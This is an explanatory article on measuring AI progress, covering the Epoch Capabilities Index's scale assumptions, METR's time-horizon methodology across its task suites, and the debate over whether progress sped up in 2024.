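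The real index has much more data than this example. Many of its benchmarks overlap in difficulty, and models with mid-range scores on them constrain the slopes. Lewis accepts that a different link would change the details more than the overall picture. ECI values correlate with the models' ranks at about 0.97, so replacing the values with ranks produces a similar chart.

Lewis doesn't find this reassuring, because ranks are a poor measure of the speed of progress. If a developer released 100 small upgrades instead of one large one, its final model would climb 100 places instead of one. Lewis also points out that a typical test of human ability may have hundreds of questions and results from thousands of people. The ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks.

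### The case for a linear scale

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. For example, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

In the equation, this claim means that a 10-point gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer on any one benchmark by the same factor, wherever the gain occurs on the scale. The logistic curve is simple and standard in educational testing, and it matches the rough S-shape of many benchmark trends. The index has also passed some outside checks, such as predicting time horizons for models not used to fit the line.

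The factor differs between benchmarks, though. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, respectively.

| | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 25% | 39% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 72% | 59% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 13 | about 35 |
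| Effect of a 10-point gain on the odds | 8.2 times | 2.2 times |

According to Lewis, one unit would mean the same on every test only if all the tests had the same slope. Psychologists call this case the *Rasch model*. Test makers could in principle select AI benchmarks with equal slopes, but the resulting scale would still measure how well models answer benchmark questions. Lewis sees no reason why that should be proportional to broader capability.

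Epoch AI's defence is good enough for rough statements about several years of progress, such as that the frontier rose by about 13 points a year on this index. It gives much weaker support to the claim that one step was twice as large as another, especially if the steps were measured on different tests. Such a claim needs to hold under other reasonable link functions, and the similar R² values do not show that it does.

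### Tying the scale to people

An ECI value has no obvious practical meaning on its own. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing it with the values of familiar models. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI also translates ECI values into expected benchmark scores. In its data, GPT-5 has an ECI of about 150 and scored around 90% on OTIS Mock AIME and just over 25% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. Neither method shows how a model compares with people.

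Like an IQ score, the ECI summarizes performance on many tests, but its scale is defined relative to two AI models rather than a human population. On the IQ scale, that population's average is set at 100 and its standard deviation is 15. Epoch AI notes that the ECI's difficulty estimates reflect what is hard for AI systems, which may be easy for people.

One way to add people to the index is to treat a group of human test takers as another model and estimate its capability from its scores, but different tests could give very different estimates. With the slope and difficulty above, a human score of 97% on the first ARC-AGI corresponds to an ECI of about 162, well above GPT-5. On FrontierMath, most adults would probably score close to zero, like models with an ECI of 130 or below. The average of these two estimates wouldn't describe how people perform on either test.

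Lewis explains this by saying that people differ along one common axis and language models along another, and that the two align poorly. A single number would describe people's results on AI benchmarks, or models' results on IQ tests, less well than it describes each group's results on its own tests. The *ADELE technical blog* makes a similar point, comparing separate tests for people and AI to separate tests for children and adults.

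Using several scales would reduce the problem. A human group could then rank ahead of the best models at solving unfamiliar puzzles and behind them in scientific knowledge. Each ability would have its own date for when AI overtook that group, rather than a single overall date.

The claims the scale can support also depend on which human reference it uses. A percentile is the share of a population that a model beats, so it stops being informative once the model beats everyone. Levels of expertise, such as layperson, graduate and specialist, extend further and are easier to understand. But they are only ranked, with no measured distance between them, so the time a model takes to get from one level to the next doesn't give a rate of progress.

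Linking ECI to time horizons is attractive because working time has a true zero and a familiar unit. Bond and Lang described a similar approach for school tests, which ties scores to an outcome with its own units. But the formula from Ho and colleagues predicts time horizons from the general index alone. The time horizons they used come from software-related tasks, yet any two models with the same ECI get the same prediction, even if one is much better at programming.

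## METR's time horizons across three task suites

The best-known time horizons come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and works out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. Lee credits METR's chart with much of the recent impression that AI progress is accelerating. But METR has changed its tasks twice, from the original suite (TH1) to TH1.1 and then to TH2, so the trend in hours also depends on how the versions are joined.

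### From human hours to a horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation times each task by paying professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

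Each model then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a separate logistic curve for each model:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^β. If a model has a two-hour horizon and β is 1, its odds on a 30-minute task are 4, so it should succeed 80% of the time, compared with 20% on an eight-hour task.

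The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

$$h_{80} = h \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with β = 0.5 it is a sixteenth. METR (2026) notes that the two horizons are therefore not fully independent. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its curve becomes flatter.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster. The model's chance of success varies among tasks of that length and isn't even on every one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

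### The first suite and its revision

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Their suite had 170 tasks from three sources: HCAST, which supplied many of the longer tasks; RE-Bench, a few machine-learning research problems; and SWAA, a new set of short software tasks. The frontier horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The join between the short and long tasks is one suspected cause of an apparent change of pace in 2024.

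In January 2026 METR replaced this suite with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and left 102 unchanged. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR calls this 20% more rapid progress, which matches the drop in doubling time, but the number of doublings a year rises by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8. The horizon grows about sevenfold a year on the new figure and between four- and fivefold on the old one.

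The longer trend, from 2019, stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept the TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not tested on the new suite.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, so the faster trend since 2023 could come from the new tasks or from the different set of models. The models in both versions help separate the two explanations.

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
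|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Time horizons were shorter on TH1.1 than on TH1 for the weakest models and longer for the stronger ones. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 54-fold on TH1 and 91-fold on TH1.1. Both figures compare the same two models, so a change in the set of models cannot explain the difference.

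Costa's audit, which also linked MMLU to MMLU-Pro, fitted a line to the logarithms of seven models' horizons on the two suites. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Fitting the seven models in the table gives a similar slope, 1.26. With Costa's slope, a horizon that doubles on TH1 grows 2.3-fold on TH1.1, so the same models appear to progress about a fifth faster on the new suite. Dividing the old doubling time by the slope gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR found. The new tasks, rather than the change of models, can therefore account for most of the apparent speed-up.

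Seven models are too few to determine the exact share. Across Costa's interval, the predicted doubling time ranges from 119 to 162 days. But the interval narrowly excludes a slope of 1, unlike the one for the MMLU link. METR makes a looser comparison, noting that 131 days lies within the TH1 confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. It adds that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks.

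The change of software is a third possible cause. METR ran three models on both suites with both kinds of software (horizons in minutes):

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The software made almost no difference on the new tasks. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, the old software, but that effect is too small and uneven to produce the pattern in the previous table. With Vivaria, switching to the new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% and lowered GPT-4o's by about a third. METR concludes that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Each doubling time can be right for its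 own set of tasks.

### When a model reaches the end of the suite

METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves to find where a curve crosses 50%. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the TH1.1 rate. The lower end would put Opus 4.6 roughly level with its predecessor.

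Sparse data was a problem even before models approached the ceiling. *How to game the METR plot* examines Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose original horizon was 59 minutes even though it succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours. It solved none of the tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by making the curves too flat. The fitting procedure included *regularization*, a penalty on large values of β. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, and there is little evidence about longer ones. A curve through that point reaches 50% at 8 hours if β is 1, but at 11.3 hours if the penalty lowers β to 0.8. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models' horizons.

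Other reasonable choices also tend to lower the newest estimates:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Use another plausible curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Count every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours | Down by 10–15% |
| Correct for noise in human times | Down by about 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Use only private tasks | Down by 40% for Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes |

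These effects overlap, so they can't be added together. METR finds that reasonable choices generally give results within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. Still, a correction that lowers the time horizons of new models more than those of old ones also makes the trend less steep.

Opus 4.6's time horizon is almost five hours shorter when the public tasks are excluded, which shows that a few tasks can change the result substantially. Almost all of the drop comes from removing RE-Bench, which has only five tasks, all public. Opus 4.6 did far better on them than Opus 4.5. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine because Opus 4.6 is strong on this type of optimisation problem.

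Very easy tasks can also distort the estimate. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all of those failures to successes, the fitted 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The failures on short tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and without them it dropped faster on long tasks.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) observes that the logistic curve is a convenient choice, not a theory of how models solve problems. On a set of mathematical programming problems, the paper compared it with a curve in which success declines exponentially as the time humans need increases. The two curves ranked models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar magnitude. The choice of curve has more effect on horizons near the length of the longest tasks in a suite.

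In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that the suite has a ceiling only because METR asks for 50% success, and that plenty of room remains at 80%. He is right that the 80% horizon is further from the limit, since it was only a little over an hour for Opus 4.6. But it also depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and some of METR's alternative fits doubled it.

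### Longer tasks, and tasks without a right answer

METR then built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months on METR's third suite, TH2. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

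The new doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. This falls between the two TH1.1 doubling times, which were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so it doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up. A fair comparison would use the same models and starting date on both suites.

Longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but their human times are less certain. Hiring several experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive, and some may give up. Even on TH1.1, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. For the rest, a researcher estimated the human time, sometimes with an expert's help. On tasks that people had also completed, METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

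The longest tasks in a noisy list are also more likely to have overestimated lengths, because some reached the top of the list through error. The effect on the trend depends on the pattern of the errors. If every estimate is twice the true length, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. But if one-hour estimates are right and tasks estimated at 100 hours really take 50, progress that looks like 6.6 doublings is really 5.6. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then correspond to a true one of 4.2 months.

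Missing human times can also be inferred from the models' own results. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it. On tasks with known human times, this difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, so the fitted line can be used to estimate human times for new tasks. With this method, the 50% horizon doubled about every six months. But the inferred times don't provide an independent comparison with people. For example, a puzzle that takes a person five minutes but that most models fail would count as a long task.

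Kinniment and colleagues also include a capability index, MCI, and explain in an appendix how they modelled it. An index can compare models without a human completion time for every task, but the distances between its scores depend on modelling assumptions, as with the ECI.

Some of the new tasks have no automatic pass-or-fail scoring. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. In another, they rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments when testing Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September (METR, 2026).

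The result for evaluation design is harder to interpret. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that Opus 5.5 and other new models reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The most cautious reading is that models have improved but are still close to the minimum standard. The labels are only ordinal, so the change can't be compared with a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

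The report appeared two weeks after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which relied on evidence from inside a company rather than on a task suite.

### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the strongest attack on the whole approach, concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Witkin criticises the original tasks as contrived and says the human completion times come from a very small, biased sample of the researchers' peers.

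METR concedes much of the first point. Its original paper lists several ways the tasks differ from ordinary work. Software scores all the tasks, none involves dealing with other people or AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

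METR describes its testers as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their ordinary job. Individual times also vary a lot, with 80% within about a factor of three of the task's true length.

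A slow or unrepresentative group of testers biases estimates of AI's level more than estimates of its growth. If the testers take three times as long as experienced staff on every task, all horizons are three times too long, but the doubling time is correct. The doubling time would be wrong only if the bias changed with task length, for instance if background knowledge saved more time on large projects than on small ones.

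Unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem, because models might improve faster on clean tasks than on messy ones. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. This is somewhat reassuring, but many of those results also come from benchmarks with clear answers. When a benchmark had only an overall published score, METR couldn't estimate both the horizon and the slope, so it assumed the average slope from its own tasks (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025).

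Developers have begun to publish results on real work. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR did not measure those longer horizons, and an hour of a newcomer's time is not equivalent to an hour of an OpenAI researcher's. But Naam cites an estimate that the two differ by at most a factor of ten, which would still leave a considerable gap.

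Naam also argues that the 80% horizon on real work is growing much more slowly than forecasts predicted. The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) look better at first. Agents' estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Both descriptions can be true. Putting each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates gives these rough horizons:

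| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1.00 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changes, because the curve becomes flatter. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. But the example shows that a time horizon has the same growth rate at different success rates only if the slope stays about the same. METR's 50% and 80% trends have been very similar on its own suite, but this may not hold for work inside a company.

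### Is twice as long twice as capable?

Although time is a ratio scale, a model with a ten-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a five-hour horizon.

If Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, the difference is 426 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, this one upgrade would be a larger advance than everything from the first computer program to Opus 4.5. METR's January estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 leads to the same odd conclusion.

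On a logarithmic scale, the step is 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.4 doublings between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. That is still large for one upgrade, but it no longer exceeds all earlier AI progress combined.

Early 2026 was not special either, because in any series that keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. By Lee's figures, GPT-3.5 could do 30-second tasks and GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks, so GPT-4's gain in minutes was seven times as large as all previous progress. Anyone who measures capability in minutes will see a record increase at almost every stage of a steady exponential trend.

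METR's chart uses a logarithmic axis, which shows each doubling as an equal step. This is more sensible, but it is still a choice of scale. Lewis suggests in *General capability* that a model's horizon is roughly an exponential function of its total score on METR's tasks. The hours would then be the same score expressed in different units, and they would grow exponentially because of how the time humans need increases with task difficulty.

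*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives this argument some statistical support. It fits a model in which difficulty need not rise linearly with the logarithm of human time, and it estimates each AI model's ability directly rather than in hours. Once shifted and rescaled, these abilities are almost identical to the values on METR's logarithmic chart, and closer to them than the time horizons from the same statistical model are. METR's method may therefore be measuring general ability on the suite, even though its axis is labelled in hours. If the true relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of time is curved, those labels are wrong, but the values may still be a useful measure of ability.

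*BRIDGE* found that the relationship was close to a straight line, which favours METR's labels. But its tasks may not be representative of work that takes weeks or months. Going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task may require a real improvement in planning, while someone who can already manage a 100-hour project may need much less extra skill to manage a 200-hour one. In that case, a model's ability could improve at a constant rate while its time horizon doubled faster and faster.

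## Did progress speed up in 2024? Two indices and one disputed bend

Both the ECI and METR's time horizons appear to rise faster after 2024 than before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the change in April 2024. On the paper's original scale, the best models gained 0.352 units of capability a year before that month and 0.689 afterwards, or 1.95 times as much. METR's first paper had noted a possible change in the same year, when the doubling time of the horizon seemed to fall from seven months to four, which would be a speed-up of 1.75 times.

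Epoch AI treats a change in the ECI's slope as a change in the pace of AI progress. That holds only if the index's units stay the same size on both sides of the bend, but more than half of the tests came out after it. If the newer tests stretch the scale, the slope can change even though the pace of progress hasn't.

### Fitting a line with a bend

A *piecewise regression* fits a line that may change slope. With one bend, the equation is

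$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

Here *y* is the capability score, *t* is the date, and τ (tau) is the date of the bend, or breakpoint. The slope is *b* before the breakpoint and *b* + *c* after it. To estimate τ, a computer tries many dates, fits *a*, *b* and *c* for each, and keeps the date that gives the smallest total squared error.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applied this method to 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The fit uses only the 17 that set a record on the ECI when they came out. 8 April 2024 fitted best of the 5,000 candidate dates. The frontier rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 per year after it.

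A bent line can always fit at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters. Epoch AI therefore compared the two with AIC and BIC, standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. These favoured the bent line by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. The bent line also came out ahead in most of 2,000 resampled datasets, but the bend's size and date varied widely. The 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

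| Series | Date of bend | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, models since 2023 | April 2024 | 1.95 times |
| ECI, same paper with older models added | mid-2024 | about 1.7 times |
| ECI, later analysis | 8 April 2024 | 1.85 times |
| METR's horizons, first paper | 2024 | 1.75 times |
| METR's horizons, later analysis | October 2024 | 1.4 times |

### How often the method raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested their method for finding breakpoints on simulated models whose capability rose steadily and then, at a known point, began to rise faster. Each model had scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the method used only those scores to look for the change.

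When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method usually detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The researchers then simulated steady progress, and the method falsely detected a speed-up in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the amount of noise and the length of the observation period.

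An alarm is therefore weak evidence on its own. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. Someone who started with even odds should end up no more than 72% confident. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Their alarm threshold was a doubling, and the real data fell just short at 1.95 times.

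The 38% figure may be too pessimistic for 2024, because we now have about two years of records after the bend rather than a few months. But it also leaves out an important source of false alarms, changes in what the tests measure, because each simulated model had only one capability.

### Reasoning models as the cause

If the bend is real, the obvious cause is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to data up to the start of that month and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's records. Reasoning models set all of those records.

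Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a more thorough comparison. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. The curves included a straight line, a bent line and several smoothly accelerating curves. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the WeirdML V2 benchmark.

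The first three measures showed a speed-up, but WeirdML V2 did not. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the first three best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Some other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact shape of the speed-up remains uncertain.

An update with data from September 2026 supports the two-line description. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

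The estimated bend in April 2024 comes five months too early for this explanation, but the one-off jump could account for that. The equation above can't represent a jump because its two lines must meet at the breakpoint. In the September 2026 fit, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other line. Extended backwards, it meets the other line in early February 2024. Forcing the two lines to meet can therefore place the bend months before the first reasoning model.

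A second mismatch is that models without reasoning also sped up, which is harder to explain. In Epoch AI's data, the best score among them rose only 0.3 points between March 2023 (GPT-4, at 126.2) and February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus, at 126.5). It rose 11 points over the next year, and 3.5 of those came before September 2024, too early for reasoning models to have caused them.

One explanation is that GPT-4's score is wrong. Its 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If the true value was near the bottom of that range, the quiet year saw more progress than the scores show, and the bend was smaller. Another is that developers changed several things at about the same time. Epoch AI lists heavier use of reinforcement learning and larger inference budgets alongside reasoning, and warns that its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is imperfect.

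### How steeper tests can bend a straight trend

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* offers a rival explanation, that the tests changed rather than the pace of AI progress. Test makers released many new benchmarks from 2024 on, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Ho and colleagues list 39 benchmarks with release dates, 22 of them from 2024 or later. The earliest of those 22 was released on 11 April 2024, three days after Epoch AI's best estimate for the date of the bend.

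Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 on had fitted slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, meaning they distinguished more sharply between models. Without regularization, the ratio was about two.

Suppose capability rises by exactly one unit a year. An old test has a slope of 1, and a new, harder test has a slope of 2. Only the model from year 3 has scores on both.

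| Year | Old test | New test | Index if the analyst assumes a new slope of 1 | Of 1.5 | Of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 73% | 12% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | | 50% | 4 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 5 | | 88% | 6 | 4.7 | 4 |

On the new test, the log-odds rise by 2 a year. An analyst who knows that the test's slope is 2 divides by it and correctly finds progress of one unit a year. An analyst who assumes that both tests are equally steep concludes that progress doubled in year 3, and one who assumes a slope of 1.5 for the new test concludes that progress sped up by a third.

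Steeper tests therefore don't distort the trend as long as the fit estimates their slopes correctly. If the new tests are twice as steep as the old ones but regularization reduced the estimate to 1.5 times, a steady trend would appear to speed up by about a third. That is too little to explain a speed-up of 1.85 or 1.95 times.

The second part of Lewis's explanation, which can produce a larger bend, is that the new tests may measure a different mixture of abilities. Suppose that knowledge always improves by one unit a year and reasoning by two, and that old tests measure only knowledge and new tests only reasoning. The analyst links the tests using large and small models from the same year. The large models happen to be one unit better at both abilities, so the two kinds of test look equally steep. The index then rises by one unit a year while it relies on the old tests and by two once it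 relies on the new ones, although neither ability has sped up.

If the analyst instead links the tests with flagships from successive years, the trend stays straight. Each flagship beats the one before by one unit of knowledge and two of reasoning, and the fit accounts for this by making the new tests twice as steep. Real data contain both kinds of comparison, so part of the difference could appear as steeper tests and part as faster progress, which is the pattern Lewis describes.

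### From short tasks to long ones

METR's suite may have a similar join, between the short tasks from SWAA, which make up about a quarter of it, and the tasks from HCAST, which make up most of the rest. Lewis found that the share of tasks models complete also rises faster from about 2024, and that the speed-up begins at a score of around 25%, where the short tasks run out.

Longer tasks should separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply, because a model has to get many steps right in a row. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task with ten independent steps rises from 35% to 60%. The gain in log-odds is 0.75 for the single step and 1.02 for the whole task. Steady improvement would then look like acceleration once models reached the longer tasks. Lewis also notes that METR's original paper found a steeper trend when it used HCAST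 alone.

The dates fit less well. In the METR results that Epoch AI published with its analysis, GPT-4 already averaged 36% in March 2023, well before the bend. But those results come from METR's first suite, and the share of short tasks may have changed when METR revised it, so this is only a reason for doubt.

### Checks on the rival explanation

WeirdML is a useful comparison because it is a single test, so its slope can't change halfway through the series. It showed no bend. Lewis treats it as close to a negative control, a case in which the suspected cause is absent and the effect should be too.

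Epoch AI explains this result differently. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real bend.

The mathematics index gives weaker support. Only one of its main tests, MATH Level 5, predates 2024, and that test's slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the newer tests. Lewis thinks this index bends less than the ECI, as it should if its tests changed less, but admits this may be wishful thinking.

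Lewis calls the analysis far from conclusive, because the same evidence would appear if the bend were real. New benchmarks may discriminate more sharply between AI models, in which case the statistical model may have corrected for this and recovered the true capabilities. The difference in slopes could also come from the choice of AI models. Most scores belong to recent models, which do so well on old benchmarks that those benchmarks can barely separate them. This could make the old benchmarks look less discriminating than they are. Lewis also had to look up some missing release dates, and chose the start of 2024 arbitrarily as the dividing line.

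### Are two indices two pieces of evidence?

If two unrelated measures bend at the same time, a fault in either one becomes a less likely explanation. If each has a 38% chance of showing a false bend and their errors are independent, both will show one only 14% of the time, and their agreement multiplies the odds of a real speed-up by up to 6.9. If a single cause produces both false bends, the second index adds no evidence, so the chance stays at 38% and the factor is at most 2.6.

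The ECI and METR's horizons are probably somewhere in between. Their methods differ, but according to Lewis, both began to rely more on long, multi-step problems around the time of the bend.

The two indices also rate many of the same models. On both scales, the frontier moved little in the year after GPT-4's release. The longest time horizon rose only from about five minutes to nine, while the ECI was nearly flat. If GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time, it would flatten the first part of both charts and make the later part look steeper by comparison. The apparent speedup would then reflect how capable one model was, rather than a fault in the tests.

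The agreement is also weaker than it first appears. Epoch AI found that the bend in METR's series came six months after the one in the ECI, outside the 90% range for the ECI's date, and that the speed-up was 40%, compared with 85% for the ECI. The mathematics index is not fully independent of the ECI either, because they share FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MATH Level 5.

Even a real speed-up on all three measures might not apply to AI as a whole. Epoch AI notes that the measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

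### The test that would settle it

The most direct test would be to run every record-setting model from 2022 to 2026 on two fixed panels of benchmarks, one mostly about knowledge and one mostly about multi-step reasoning, using the same procedure and comparable inference budgets. If the mixture of tests caused the bend, each panel should show a roughly straight line. If AI progress really sped up, at least one of the lines should bend.

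Each panel would need questions with a wide range of difficulty, so that GPT-4 doesn't score near zero and the latest models don't score near 100%. It would also need many models, because even with 17 record-setting models over four years, Epoch AI could only narrow the speed-up to between 1.3 and 3.1 times.

Nobody appears to have run such panels. WeirdML V2 comes closest, but it is one narrow test with a short history. Ho and colleagues used their refits with random sets of benchmarks to check the average slope since 2023, not the bend. They also compared two link functions but did not report how large the bend was under each.

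Refitting the index to only the old or only the new benchmarks would need no new test runs, but Lewis decided against it because the data are already sparse. With even fewer scores, noise could hide a real bend, so failing to find one would be little evidence that none exists.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a 2026 analysis, replaced the single capability with four and added human test takers. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark had a score. One of the four abilities, "Legacy QA", depends mainly on older question-answering tests. The eight tests that measure it most purely have no results for any model released after mid-2024, so there is no direct way to see whether progress on them changed pace.

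The analysis proposes running these tests on current models. That would fill part of the gap, but most of the latest models tested had already scored around 90%. To measure the pace on both sides of the bend, testers would need to give harder questions of the same kind to both old and new models.

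## From GPT-4 to GPT-5: judging the field by one flagship release

Most people judge the pace of AI by how much better the latest famous model seems than the one before, rather than by an index. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Within days, several prominent commentators took it as evidence that progress had stalled.

### The case for a stall

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* lists some of the reactions. New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote two days after the release that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong.

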